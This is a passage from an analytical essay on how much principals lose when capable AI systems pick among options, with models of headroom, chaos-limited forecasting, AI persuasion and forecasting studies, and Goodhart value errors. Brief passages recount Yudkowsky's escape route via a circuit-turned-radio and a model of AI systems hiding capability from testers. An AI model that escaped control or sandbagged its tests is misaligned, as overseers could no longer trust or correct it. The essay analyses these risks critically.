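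Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined the evidence in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and found no such collapse into two clusters. They also objected that the original work had compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, because any two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than either resembles a recipe. Much of the measured similarity came from this choice of comparison, although some remained after they allowed for it. Changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied. They do not claim to have settled whether the hivemind is real, but their results suggest that a user who accepts a model's first few answers may see only part of the range it can produce.

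Varied or unusual ideas also have to work. In earlier studies, reviewers had judged research ideas from language models to be more novel than those of human experts. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025) tested such ideas by recruiting 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned projects, some based on experts' ideas and others on a model's. Reviewers then scored the finished work. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists how much the average scores changed between idea and finished project:

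| Quality rated | Change for AI ideas | Change for human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Expected or actual effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

The AI ideas initially scored higher on effectiveness, at 6.00 against 4.83. Their final score was lower, at 4.13 against 4.78, but that difference was not statistically significant. The models are now several generations old, and newer ones may do better.

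The eleventh-century householder underrated the air conditioner because he did not understand it, whereas the reviewers overrated ideas that nobody had tried. An option that a principal would choose from its description may therefore turn out worse than the principal's current one. Counting every attractive proposal as an unseen better option would exaggerate how many exist, especially in fields where testing a proposal takes months.

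### A wider search or a better choice

Greater capability most clearly widens the search when a system can test its attempts easily and build on the ones that work. AlphaEvolve's evaluator and the Lean proof checker both allow this. A system that makes fewer errors per step can then follow much longer chains of reasoning. Software can also calculate a bus timetable's journey times and vehicle requirements in seconds, so a more capable system should find workable timetables that a weaker one would not.

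When training mainly rewards success on problems that a model can already solve, greater capability is more likely to mean a better choice within the same range of options. The same is true when a person fixes the range in advance, as the council would if it asked only for a better arrangement of routes and stops.

The two are hardest to tell apart for open-ended plans that nobody can test quickly, which probably include most of what a council or a company would ask an AI system to design. A more capable system might propose sharing vehicles unprompted, because it can combine facts about the schools, the hospital and the depot that no single planner has put together. The mathematical results make this plausible, since many of AlphaEvolve's improvements were new combinations of standard ideas. But AlphaEvolve could discard bad combinations within minutes, while a town might need to run the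 buses for a year to find out whether the plan worked.

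## The objection that most tasks leave little room for improvement

A year-long trial of a new bus plan is worthwhile only if the plan could turn out much better than the old one. Many tasks leave no room for such an improvement. An AI system can't play noughts and crosses better than a careful ten-year-old, however capable it becomes, so its principal loses nothing by settling for the child's moves. If most tasks were like this, principals would lose very little from a wide capability gap.

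Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, raises this objection in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), a list of weaknesses in the usual argument that AI could destroy humanity. An AI system can vastly outperform people at a task only if there is room above the human level. Grace calls this room "headroom", the distance between the best human result on a task and its ceiling, the best result any agent could reach.

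### Tasks with little headroom and tasks with a lot

In some tasks, such as noughts and crosses or reliably solving a Rubik's cube, people know what the best performance looks like and can get close to it. In other tasks, people already get most of the value. Grace's example is the fork, whose worth lies mostly in having a handle with prongs on the end. She estimates that today's forks are 95 per cent as good as they can be. Machines might improve forks more than twice as fast as human designers, but they can't make one twice as good. There may be thousands of better forks that nobody has thought of, but a principal who buys an ordinary one forgoes at most 5 per cent of the possible value. The loss is similarly limited in any bounded distribution whose ordinary options lie near the top.

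A task can also leave little room for improvement because it is too hard. Doing much better may require more computation than anyone could ever carry out, or the result may depend on a chaotic system. Grace doubts, for example, that AI can predict the weather much further ahead than people can.

Grace expects a lot of headroom where people use very inefficient methods. For example, people can hold only a few digits in their heads, so they could have guessed before calculators existed that a machine would beat them at arithmetic. She suspects that her own thinking about macroeconomics mostly uses her intuitions about water. Headroom is also likely where doing a task twice as fast is twice as good and thinking time limits the speed, and where theory suggests that the best possible performance is far beyond anything yet seen. She offered chess as a possible example of the last case but didn't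 know how high perfect play would be rated. Regan estimates that it would be rated 700 to 1,200 points above the best humans.

Competitive tasks are harder to classify. Suppose two companies face each other in court, each with an AI lawyer. If one system passes over the winning argument, its principal loses the case, which may be a very large opportunity cost. But if both systems improve equally, the court still finds for one side, and the two companies together are no better off. Grace therefore counts such tasks as having headroom for AI to beat people, but not for producing more value overall.

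She guesses that there is a lot of room for improvement in the domains that matter, but she says this isn't obvious. She also describes a world in which she is wrong, where people soon get better at resisting better advertisements. Better business decisions add only a little value there, because most products already fulfill much of their potential. Schemes can get only slightly more complicated than today's before there is too much uncertainty to plan them.

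Even if most tasks leave little room for improvement, principals could still lose a lot. Suppose a council delegates 100 tasks. In 95 of them, the best unseen option is worth one point more than the chosen one, and in the other five it is worth 25 points more. The council loses 95 + 125 = 220 points, more than half of them on the five tasks. The objection therefore has to cover the tasks with large gaps as well as the typical ones.

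Headroom also differs from what a particular principal stands to lose, because it is measured from the best human result, which few principals get. If the best transport planners could have given the bus town a network worth 80, and no network could be worth more than 85, the task has five points of headroom. But the council approved plan A, which was worth only 60, so it lost 25 points compared with the best possible network.

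### The same result, faster or more cheaply

AI Impacts (2022) gives simpler examples of tasks in which people already get most of the value: choosing lunch from a menu, making a booking and writing down a phone number. It adds that an AI system could still do these substantially faster or more cheaply than a person.

In forecasting, AI can already produce an answer similar to an expert's in far less time and for far less money. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander asked an AI forecasting system whether a new philanthropic project would help halve the rate of colds by 2040. The system read 212 sources and put the chance at 7 per cent. A second system put it at 8.8 per cent, and a human superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record at predicting events, gave a range of 5 to 10 per cent. As far as anyone can tell, the first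 system's answer was no better than hers, but it took five minutes and cost $8. A team of superforecasters would have taken weeks and charged tens of thousands of dollars.

Speed adds few options that a principal couldn't imagine, because anyone can imagine the same job done sooner. But a low price can make other things worth doing. The town in the bus example redesigned its network once in fifty years because a redesign was slow and expensive. If a new timetable cost almost nothing, the system could write one every night to fit the next day's hospital appointments. The councillors might well overlook that option, because the timetables they have known lasted for years.

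### How chaos limits forecasts

The best-understood limit on improvement comes from chaos. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially with time, so even exact knowledge of the laws of motion doesn't help much if the starting point is slightly wrong. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that this limits prediction even for an agent with unlimited memory and computing power, because every measurement has finite precision and quantum physics rules out a perfect one.

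Write e₀ for the error at the start of a forecast and T for the time in which errors double. After t days the error is

e(t) = e₀ × 2^(t/T).

If the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches E, it stays useful for

t = T × log₂(E/e₀)

days. The logarithm is the reason why better measurement buys so little. Suppose errors double every five days, the figure that an early computer model of the atmosphere produced in the 1960s. A forecast that starts with an error of half a degree and becomes useless at four degrees lasts three doublings, or 15 days. Halving the starting error adds five days. Making the measurements ten times as precise adds about 17 days, and making them a million times as precise adds about 100. A forecaster with instruments a million times better than today's would still see less than four months ahead.

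In the real atmosphere, better measurements extend forecasts less than this formula predicts, because errors at small scales grow faster than errors at large ones. Heninger and Johnson put the current limit of useful weather simulations at about ten days. A 2019 study found that cutting today's starting errors tenfold would extend skilful forecasts in the middle latitudes only to about 15 days. If the first halving of the error added five days and each later halving added half as much as the one before, all possible improvements together would add 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … = 10 days. Better instruments could then never extend forecasts beyond a fixed limit, whereas under purely exponential error growth they could always extend them a little further.

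Some features of chaotic systems remain predictable. For example, people can forecast that a town will be warmer in July than in January, even though they can't forecast its temperature on a particular day next July. In simple chaotic systems, the statistics are often predictable even when the details aren't, and Heninger and Johnson think a superintelligence could be better than people at predicting them. In messier systems, the statistics may also change unpredictably. Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable too, which would make people harder to manipulate.

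### Weather forecasts beyond two weeks

Meteorologists have long thought that forecasts of particular weather events could not have much skill beyond about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, tested this limit with GraphCast, an AI weather model. They started from the standard reconstruction of the atmosphere on a given day, ran GraphCast forward and compared its forecast with the weather that followed. They then traced the errors back through the network to find which small changes in the starting conditions would reduce them, made those changes and ran the model again. They did this for 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020.

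After ten days, the adjusted forecasts had on average 86 per cent less squared error than the ordinary ones, and the least improved of the 732 had 77 per cent less. Vonich and Hakim used only the first 14 days of weather after each starting time to make the adjustments, but the adjusted forecasts stayed better than the ordinary ones until about day 30. For 61 of the starting times, they used 32 days instead. These forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns stayed above the usual threshold for practical usefulness until day 27.5 and kept some skill until day 33.

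These forecasts depend on hindsight, because the method uses the weather from the rest of March to find the right starting conditions for 1 March. Vonich and Hakim present the result as a proof that such starting conditions exist and leave open whether anyone could find them in time to make a real forecast. When they fed the same conditions into a different model, Pangu-Weather, the largest reduction in its error was 21 per cent, four days into the forecast. Much of the adjustment must therefore have compensated for GraphCast's own faults.

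The model is also open to doubt, because the version of GraphCast they used divides the world into squares about 110 kilometres across at the equator, too coarse to represent the small disturbances from which errors are supposed to spread fastest. Researchers still disagree about whether AI weather models reproduce this spread, known as the "butterfly effect", and *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) asks whether its absence is a feature or a bug. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine current models for a simulated year and found that many broke down, with temperatures and winds that blew up, drifted or lost their seasons.

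The experiment still weakens the case for a known, fixed limit at two weeks. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) argues more generally that error which looks irreducible may shrink with better data and models. Any estimate of the limit is partly a guess about measurements that nobody has made yet.

Vonich and Hakim's method also brings out an ambiguity in the idea of a better option, which can mean better in hindsight or better given what could have been known at the time. A £2 lottery ticket that wins Saturday's jackpot was, in hindsight, much the best purchase available, but no agent could have picked it out on Friday. If an AI system failed to buy that ticket, it lost nothing the principal could have had. An opportunity cost should therefore compare the chosen option with the best one the system could have identified from what it could have known at the time. Because of chaos,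 many options are good only in hindsight, and these should not count as unseen better options.

### Being far from omniscient and still far above humans

Limits on prediction still leave room for performance well above the human level. A system that did the work of a million careful planners, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person, couldn't forecast next year's weather either, but it would almost certainly plan a better bus network than the council.

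Many good plans don't depend on predicting what can't be predicted. A roof, for example, keeps out rain that nobody forecast. Buses on a busy line tend to bunch together, because a late bus finds more passengers waiting at each stop, which makes it later still. No controller can work out at noon which buses will be bunched at five, but one who watches the line can prevent bunching by holding a bus for a minute whenever the gap ahead of it starts to close.

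This works only while somebody keeps watching and correcting. If the controller stops, the buses bunch again. Chaos therefore does the most damage to plans that a principal must set long in advance, such as a route that depends on where people will want to live in twenty years. It does less damage to plans that someone can adjust along the way, and a more capable system may be much better at adjusting them.

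### The prediction about forecasting and persuasion

In their essay AI as Normal Technology (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they think there are relatively few real-world cognitive tasks in which human limitations matter so much that AI can far surpass people, as it did in chess. In many other tasks, they expect randomness in the world itself to cause a high "irreducible error", and they think human performance is already close to that limit.

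They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at two specific tasks, which makes the claim easy to check. The first is forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. The second is persuading people to act against their own self-interest. If they are right, a more capable system can't foresee a plan's consequences much further ahead than its principal can, and few plans are foreseeably much better.

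*AI is not normal technology*, a critical reply on the forum LessWrong, counts both predictions among those that events have falsified or soon will. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on the persuasion prediction. It compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders in 18,978 written conversations. In the first three of its four studies, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. A control group discussed a neutral topic with an AI system. The table shows how far each human group moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further the AI systems moved it.

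| Human persuaders | Number | Shift by humans, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a tournament of 1,154 people | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI system that had beaten them and looked up what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. In the first two studies, no individual person's estimate exceeded the average for AI.

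In a fourth study, canvassers from a fundraising firm competed against an AI system to get people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI system raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with the control group, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

These results show that AI can exceed the human level in written persuasion, but they don't quite refute Narayanan and Kapoor. Changing one's mind about a policy is not acting against one's own interest, and neither, for most people, is giving pennies to a children's charity. The human persuaders also worked alone and could not paste in prepared text, whereas the prediction allowed for teams with simple tools. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants in the opinion studies again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect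 had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had vanished for both. It may be fairly easy to exceed people at changing opinions briefly, and much harder to change opinions permanently.

Why the AI systems won matters more to the question of unseen better options than how much they won by. They wrote 294 words per reply with hardly any delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the lead over the coached debaters disappeared. So the AI systems' advantage seems to have come mostly from presenting more facts, and there is little sign that they found arguments no debater could have imagined. This is Grace's case of a task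 limited by speed. A charity that used a canvasser instead of the AI system would have missed out on a good deal of money, but it could easily have imagined the better option.

The experiments also contain a small example of a ceiling. The AI systems led the human persuaders by 8.7 points among participants who started out fairly opposed to a proposal, at the lower quartile of agreement, but by only 3.7 points at the upper quartile. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that people who already agreed may have had less room to move.

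### Forecasting tournaments

A common measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in October 2025 superforecasters scored 0.081 on ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasts, and GPT-4.5 scored 0.101.

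By July 2026 that gap had mostly closed. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. These questions often concern one-off events, so forecasters have no long series of data to extrapolate.

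The institute acknowledges a weakness in the comparison. Its superforecasters last made predictions in 2024, and the AI systems have answered different questions since then, so the ranking relies on a statistical adjustment. Warren Hatch, whose company Good Judgment organises the best-known group of superforecasters, objects in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that nobody has asked superforecasters and AI systems the same questions at the same time. He has an obvious stake, but the objection is fair. The institute planned to collect new forecasts from superforecasters in the autumn of 2026.

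People and AI systems answer the same questions in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament of about fifty questions held each season. Astral Codex Ten reports that people took the first two places in the spring of 2026 and an AI system came third. With so few questions, luck decides much of the order. The AI system was fortieth midway through the summer tournament, and only two of the people in the spring top ten were in the top ten again.

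When AI systems match human performance, we still don't know how much better performance could get. If people are already close to the limit, the systems should level off there; otherwise, they should pass people and keep improving. Alexander accepts that this is a good test and expects a decisive answer within about two years.

In a later post, *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, he considers how much room there could be. The case for little room comes from Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study comparing prediction markets with very simple statistical models. The markets' errors were only 3 per cent smaller for sports results and 6 per cent smaller for cinema takings. The simple models may already have captured nearly everything anyone could know beforehand.

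Alexander replies that sport is a poor guide, because leagues work hard to keep teams evenly matched and results uncertain. In the sports data, the markets' Brier score was 0.04 better than the score from always answering 50 per cent. On Metaculus, where most questions concern world events, professional forecasters beat that baseline by 0.13, about three times the improvement that the sports data would suggest was possible.

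He then makes three rough guesses at how good the best possible forecaster could be. He supposes that it would improve on today's best people as much as earlier advances improved on what came before, or as much as chess programs have improved on grandmasters. If a market gave a 50 per cent chance to an event that was going to happen, the best possible forecaster would on average give it 54, 56 or 62 per cent, depending on the guess.

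These gains are larger than they look. Suppose a forecaster is well calibrated, so that events it calls 75 per cent likely happen three times in four, and suppose it is equally confident about every question that the market puts at 50 per cent. If it gives the more likely outcome a probability of q, the average probability it gives to the actual outcome is q² + (1 − q)². For this average to be 0.54, q must be about 0.64, and for it to be 0.62, q must be about 0.74. The forecaster would therefore pick the right outcome about 64 to 74 per cent of the time on questions where the market does no better than chance. That accuracy would be very useful to a council choosing between two sites for a depot.

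The guesses deserve little weight because they rest on loose analogies and, as Alexander says, some back-of-the-envelope sums done with increasing help from AI. He puts the chance that AI systems will end up far beyond the best people at about 70 per cent. According to a comment on Astral Codex Ten that makes the comparison with the weather, prediction does have some limit, but it could be close to today's best or far beyond it.

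Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has therefore held so far, but only narrowly. Even if it continues to hold, it will settle less than it seems to. Hatch points out that a forecast is only as good as the question behind it, and that in policy, finding the right question is often half the work. An AI system that answered every question no better than a superforecaster could still be much better at noticing what to ask. There may be little room to improve on the council's forecast of passenger numbers under plan A, but an AI system could ask what would happen if the council pooled the school buses, which nobody had asked.

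### Where a task ends

How much room a task leaves for improvement depends on how broadly the task is defined. Choosing lunch from a menu leaves little, since there are a dozen dishes and most diners will like several of them. Looking after someone's health for ten years involves decisions about lunch, but also about where the person works, how they sleep, which early symptoms they get checked and whether they live near a park, so it may leave a great deal. Similarly, helping people get around a town may leave much more room for improvement than arranging its transit routes and stops.

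Widening a task can only add options, so it can never lower the ceiling. It raises the ceiling most when the parts depend on one another. Suppose the town's college runs no evening classes because students couldn't get home afterwards, and the bus company runs no late buses because nobody is out. An AI system that advises each of them separately will find nothing to improve, because a late bus would run empty and an evening class would have no students. A system that advised them together could propose starting both on the same day, and the town might be 20 points better off.

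Much of the evidence for low headroom concerns narrow tasks, partly because they are easier to describe and score. This evidence doesn't show that broader tasks also have little headroom. For example, a fork may be 95 per cent as good as a fork can be even if the dinner could be much better.

The options in wider tasks are harder to judge, though. A ten-year plan for someone's health depends on illnesses, jobs and relationships that nobody can foresee, and a fair test of the plan takes ten years. As a task widens, the number of options grows, but the agent becomes less able to tell the good ones from the bad ones. Many of the extra options may be like the winning lottery ticket, which nobody can pick out in advance. The balance between these two effects probably varies a good deal from task to task, and no general argument about how much room for improvement tasks leave can settle it.

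### Rich domains and options that a good agent rules out

Yudkowsky thinks almost all real-world problems have wide boundaries, whether people want them to or not. He calls a domain rich, relative to human intelligence, if people can't search it for all the best strategies and don't know enough about how it works to rule out achieving a given goal. Noughts and crosses is not rich as an abstract game, but any real game takes place in a room, between players with bodies and bank accounts, and nearly everything in the real world is connected to many other things.

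He illustrates this with a dozen ways to win a real game of chess. A player could choose a move especially likely to fool this opponent, or could annoy them, bribe them with sweets, drug them, shoot them, swap the pieces while they look away or tamper with the cameras. The most elaborate way is to turn a badly designed circuit into a radio, use it to reach the internet and build a smarter agent there. He admits that "almost all" is vague, and for practical purposes asks only that people assign at least a one-in-three chance that they can't hold a superintelligence's strategies in their minds.

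This reasoning makes sense for someone trying to contain a hostile system, which could escape through a single overlooked route. It is a much weaker argument that principals are missing better options. Someone who asks for help with their chess doesn't want their opponent drugged. By the principal's own values, most of these options are worse than losing the game, so an agent acting in good faith would rule them out.

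Perhaps two of the dozen options survive. One is to choose a move that suits this particular opponent, which is ordinary good play. The other, the last on Yudkowsky's list, is to achieve the purpose of winning in an entirely different way. For example, if a girl wants to win at chess so that her grandfather will take her seriously, an assistant might suggest that she ask him to teach her. This option is outside the game, harmless, and quite possibly better than any move on the board.

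Ruling out options reduces the number of better ones proportionally more than it reduces the loss. In the sampling model from earlier, suppose that only one in a hundred of a system's million options is ethically acceptable, and that acceptability is unrelated to how valuable an option is otherwise. That leaves 10,000. If values are normally distributed, the best of these averages about 3.85 instead of 4.86, and a principal with ten ideas loses 2.31 instead of 3.32. The number of unseen better options falls by 99 per cent, while the loss falls by about 30 per cent. The loss could fall further if the most effective plans also tend to be the most objectionable, as they are in Yudkowsky's list.

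### Bottlenecks other than intelligence

A system may also find an excellent plan and be unable to speed it up. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, suggested asking how much an extra unit of intelligence adds to a task, as economists do for labour or land. He listed several things that can hold a task back however clever the agent is. Experiments and machinery can only run so fast. The data may not exist. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. Laws, habits and people's unwillingness to change get in the way, and physics sets absolute limits.

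All of these limits apply to plan B. The trial takes a year because it has to cover all four seasons. Nobody has counted the journeys that people don't make, and drivers need sleep. The hospital's insurers also have to agree, and the town would have to wait for them even if the system were ten times as capable.

Bottlenecks of this kind limit what any agent can achieve in a given time, so they support the objection. Amodei expected that intelligence would gradually find ways around many of them, for instance by designing faster experiments. Grace similarly imagines a brief golden age of science that is very fast only where thinking was the main bottleneck, which she thinks excludes medicine. But a bottleneck also affects which option is best, and the choice of proposal matters more when the insurers' time is scarcer. If they would take three years to review a full merger of the vehicle fleets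 but three weeks to review a contract to borrow the school buses after six, thinking of the contract would bring evening buses nearly three years sooner.

### Many small losses

Even if the objection is right about nearly every task a principal hands over, the small losses from each choice can add up. Principals may soon let AI systems make thousands of choices a year for them. No choice is better than the best one available, so an opportunity cost can't be negative, and these losses never cancel out. A household that loses £2 on each of 3,000 small purchases loses £6,000 in total.

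Whether this matters depends on how the losses combine. If they only add up, their share of the total stays the same. Someone who eats 3,650 lunches over ten years, each 95 per cent as good as the best on the menu, has enjoyed 95 per cent of the available pleasure of lunch, so the overall loss is still small. Small losses become large ones when each affects what comes after. A company that grows by 4 per cent a year when it could have grown by 5 is about a quarter smaller after thirty years than it could have been, although 4 per cent would have looked acceptable every year. Bus journeys don't compound in this way, but the cafés, evening classes and friendships that depend on a late bus might.

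## How much a principal loses when the AI misreads its values

How quickly these losses build up depends on the size of each one. So far, the sampling model has given only an upper limit on that size, which is what the principal loses if the system offers nothing better than the principal's own best idea. A system that reads the principal's values almost correctly should do much better, and adding the value error to the model shows by how much.

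### A system that ranks options slightly wrongly

Each option has a value V to the principal, and the system's estimate of that value is U. U and V are jointly normal with correlation r, and each has mean 0 and variance 1, so options that the system scores at u are worth r × u on average. The system ranks options exactly as its principal would if r = 1, and its estimates are useless if r = 0.

The system picks the option with the highest estimate. Write m for the average value of the best of N options, which is 3.24 for 1,000 options and 4.86 for a million, as in the earlier table. Then, on average,

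value of the system's pick = r × m,

opportunity cost = (1 − r) × m.

With r = 0.9, a wider search gives the principal a better option but also makes it forgo more. At N = 1,000, the pick is worth 2.92, which is 0.32 less than the best option. At N = 1,000,000, the pick is worth 4.38, which is 0.49 less than the best option.

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a post about optimising a flawed measure, describes the same straight-line relation. (Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.) The post calls the measure in this case inefficient but not doomed, since optimising it harder still yields proportionally more of what people want.

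The bus network shows how a value of r might arise. Suppose that plans vary independently in journey time and evening service, and that the town values a plan at 0.6 times its journey score plus 0.8 times its evening score. A system that considers only journeys then has r = 0.6. Out of a million plans, it picks one with excellent journeys but, on average, ordinary evening service, worth 0.6 × 4.86 = 2.92 to the town. A system that gave journeys and evenings equal weight would also be wrong about the town's values, but it would have r = 0.99 and lose only 0.05. In this example, the town loses far more when the system ignores evening service than when its weights are only roughly right.

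At r = 0.9, the number of options better than the pick also stays small. About two in 1,000 options would be better than one worth 2.92, and about six in a million would be better than one worth 4.38, although an unlucky pick would leave more. So searching a thousand times as many options increases the number of unseen better ones by far less than a thousandfold, provided the system tries to find the best one.

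### Random choice among acceptable options

A system might not try to find the best plan for the council. Suppose its developers train it only on whether the council approves its plans, and the council approves any plan better than its own best idea, which is worth 1.54. The system could learn exactly which plans the council would approve and still have no reason to prefer one of them to another.

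The simplest model of such a system picks at random among all the options worth more than 1.54. Those options average 1.97 whether there are 62 or 62,000, so the principal gains nothing from the wider search. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) mentions a similar model of "satisficing", or settling for whatever is good enough, in which an agent takes any action that scores above a threshold.

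| | N = 1,000 | N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Best option available | 3.24 | 4.86 |
| Top pick of a system with r = 0.9 | 2.92 | 4.38 |
| Opportunity cost of that pick | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Random acceptable option | 1.97 | 1.97 |
| Opportunity cost of a random acceptable option | 1.27 | 2.89 |
| Principal's own best of ten | 1.54 | 1.54 |

The random chooser never misjudges whether the council would approve a plan, yet the town loses four to six times as much with it as with the system that ranks plans slightly wrongly. It also leaves about 24 better options unseen at N = 1,000 and about 24,000 at N = 1,000,000. The original claim, that unseen better options multiply and increase the principal's loss, fits this kind of system very well. Raising the threshold would help for a while, but under any fixed threshold the average value of the pick stays the same as N grows, so the loss still increases.

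There is still a serious argument for choosing at random. A system that always takes its top-scoring option tends to pick the options it has overrated most. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, distinguishes two ways this can go wrong. In regressional Goodhart, the top-scoring option is predictably a little worse than its score, as in the model above. In extremal Goodhart, the search reaches options so unusual that the scores no longer track what people value. Choosing at random from a range of actions that people already trust keeps the chance of a large error low, even if nobody knows where the errors are.

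Suppose the system's errors lose the principal an average of c per option across the trusted range. The acceptable options make up about a sixteenth of all options, so even if every error fell among them, a random acceptable option would lose the principal at most about 16c on average. For the single top pick out of a million, the same reasoning guarantees only that the loss is below 1,000,000c. But if the normal model is right, the principal gives up 0.94 at N = 1,000 and 2.40 at N = 1,000,000 in exchange for this tighter bound. Random choice is therefore attractive when a bad error would be a disaster, but it is a poor way to make low-stakes choices such as bus timetables.

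### The baseline for measuring a loss

The r = 0.9 system gives the council a better result than its own best idea, but a worse one than the best plan available. When the system searches 1,000 plans, the council gains 1.38 over its own idea and loses 0.32 relative to the best plan. When it searches a million, the gain is 2.84 and the loss is 0.49.

The case for comparing with the council's own ideas is that the council would otherwise have used them. Without the system, it would never have discovered the best plan in a million, so missing that plan is hardly a loss. This baseline also suits the decision a principal usually faces first, whether to use the system at all. At N = 1,000, a system with r above about 0.48 beats the council's own best idea, so even one with a fairly poor grasp of the town's values would be worth having.

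That tolerance is also the trouble with this baseline. At N = 1,000,000 the required correlation falls to 0.32, so the more a system could have done, the easier the standard is to meet. We don't judge human experts this way. If a doctor prescribes a drug that helps a little when a cure is in the same cupboard, the patient can fairly complain, provided the doctor could tell which bottle held the cure. This is true even though she is better off than if she had stayed at home. The bus system meets the same condition, because it had found plan B and could have proposed it at no extra cost.

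Suppose one system searches 1,000 plans with r = 0.9, and another searches a million with r = 0.6. Both give the town a plan worth 2.92, so they improve equally on the council's own ideas. But the first system's plan is only 0.32 below the best one it could have chosen, while the second's is 1.94 below. A few good questions about the town's values would improve the second system's choice a great deal and the first's much less, but a council that looked only at the results would have no reason to ask them.

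The choice of baseline matters less for deciding how much to spend on such questions. Raising r from 0.90 to 0.95 adds 0.05 × m to the value of the pick, which is 0.16 at N = 1,000 and 0.24 at N = 1,000,000. This gain is the same against either baseline because neither depends on r. It therefore seems best to use the principal's own performance as the baseline when deciding whether to delegate, and the best available option when deciding whether a system understands its principal well enough.

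As a share of the best option's lead over an average one, the loss does not grow for the r = 0.9 system, which captures 90 per cent of that lead however widely it searches. The share captured by the random chooser falls from 61 to 41 per cent.

### Whether capability improves value inference

These calculations hold r fixed while N grows, which may underestimate the more capable system. A system that can find a million workable plans might also notice from school records and taxi receipts that the town has a problem after seven o'clock, which could raise r. To keep the opportunity cost at 0.32 when N rises from 1,000 to a million, r has to rise only from 0.9 to 0.933, reducing the shortfall from perfect correlation by a third.

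This is the best reply to the claim that principals lose more as gaps widen, at least in the normal model. Whether it succeeds depends on what limits the system's understanding. More capability should help if a weaker system misread the available evidence. But if the evidence is missing, as it was from the transport strategy, more capability helps only if the system looks elsewhere or asks, and the council's approval of plan A won't prompt it to do either.

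The correlation might even fall, because people's reactions are most informative about the kinds of plan they have already seen, and a wider search brings in kinds they haven't. The table compares a system that searches a million options with one that searches 1,000 at r = 0.9.

| r when N = 1,000,000 | Result for the principal |
|---|---|
| Above 0.933 | A better option and a smaller opportunity cost |
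| 0.6 to 0.933 | A better option but a larger opportunity cost |
| 0.32 to 0.6 | A worse option, though still better than its own best of ten |
| Below 0.32 | A worse option than its own best of ten |

The second row covers a wide range and seems the most likely one for a system whose understanding of its principal improves or slips slightly. The principal would then be right to welcome the more capable system, even though it would lose more to that system's value errors.

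*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) models a designer who knows neither how capable an AI system is nor how biased its aims are. The designer tests the system and then decides which actions to permit. A system can hide capability in these tests but can't fake it. If more capable systems are less biased, the designer does as well as if she knew both facts, because passing a hard test is also evidence of good aims. If more capable systems are more biased, testing is futile, and the best she can do is offer every system the same set of permitted actions. The model concerns systems that might deliberately hide their abilities, which a system acting in good faith would not do. But it shows how much an overseer's options depend on whether capability and alignment rise together, which theory alone can't settle.

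### Bounded values and heavy-tailed errors

Value errors look fairly harmless under normal distributions because extreme errors are so rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study other distributions in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They treat the system's estimate as the true value plus an independent error, and ask what happens to the true value as the system selects more strictly by the estimate.

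In several of their cases, values have a ceiling and are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The table gives the average value of the system's pick in that setting for three kinds of error, each scaled to give r = 0.9. In the power-law case, the chance of an error larger than x is proportional to 1/x^2.5. The best of the principal's own ten options is worth 0.91 on average.

| Kind of error | Pick when N = 1,000 | Pick when N = 1,000,000 |
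|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Exponential | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Power law | 0.66 | 0.51 |

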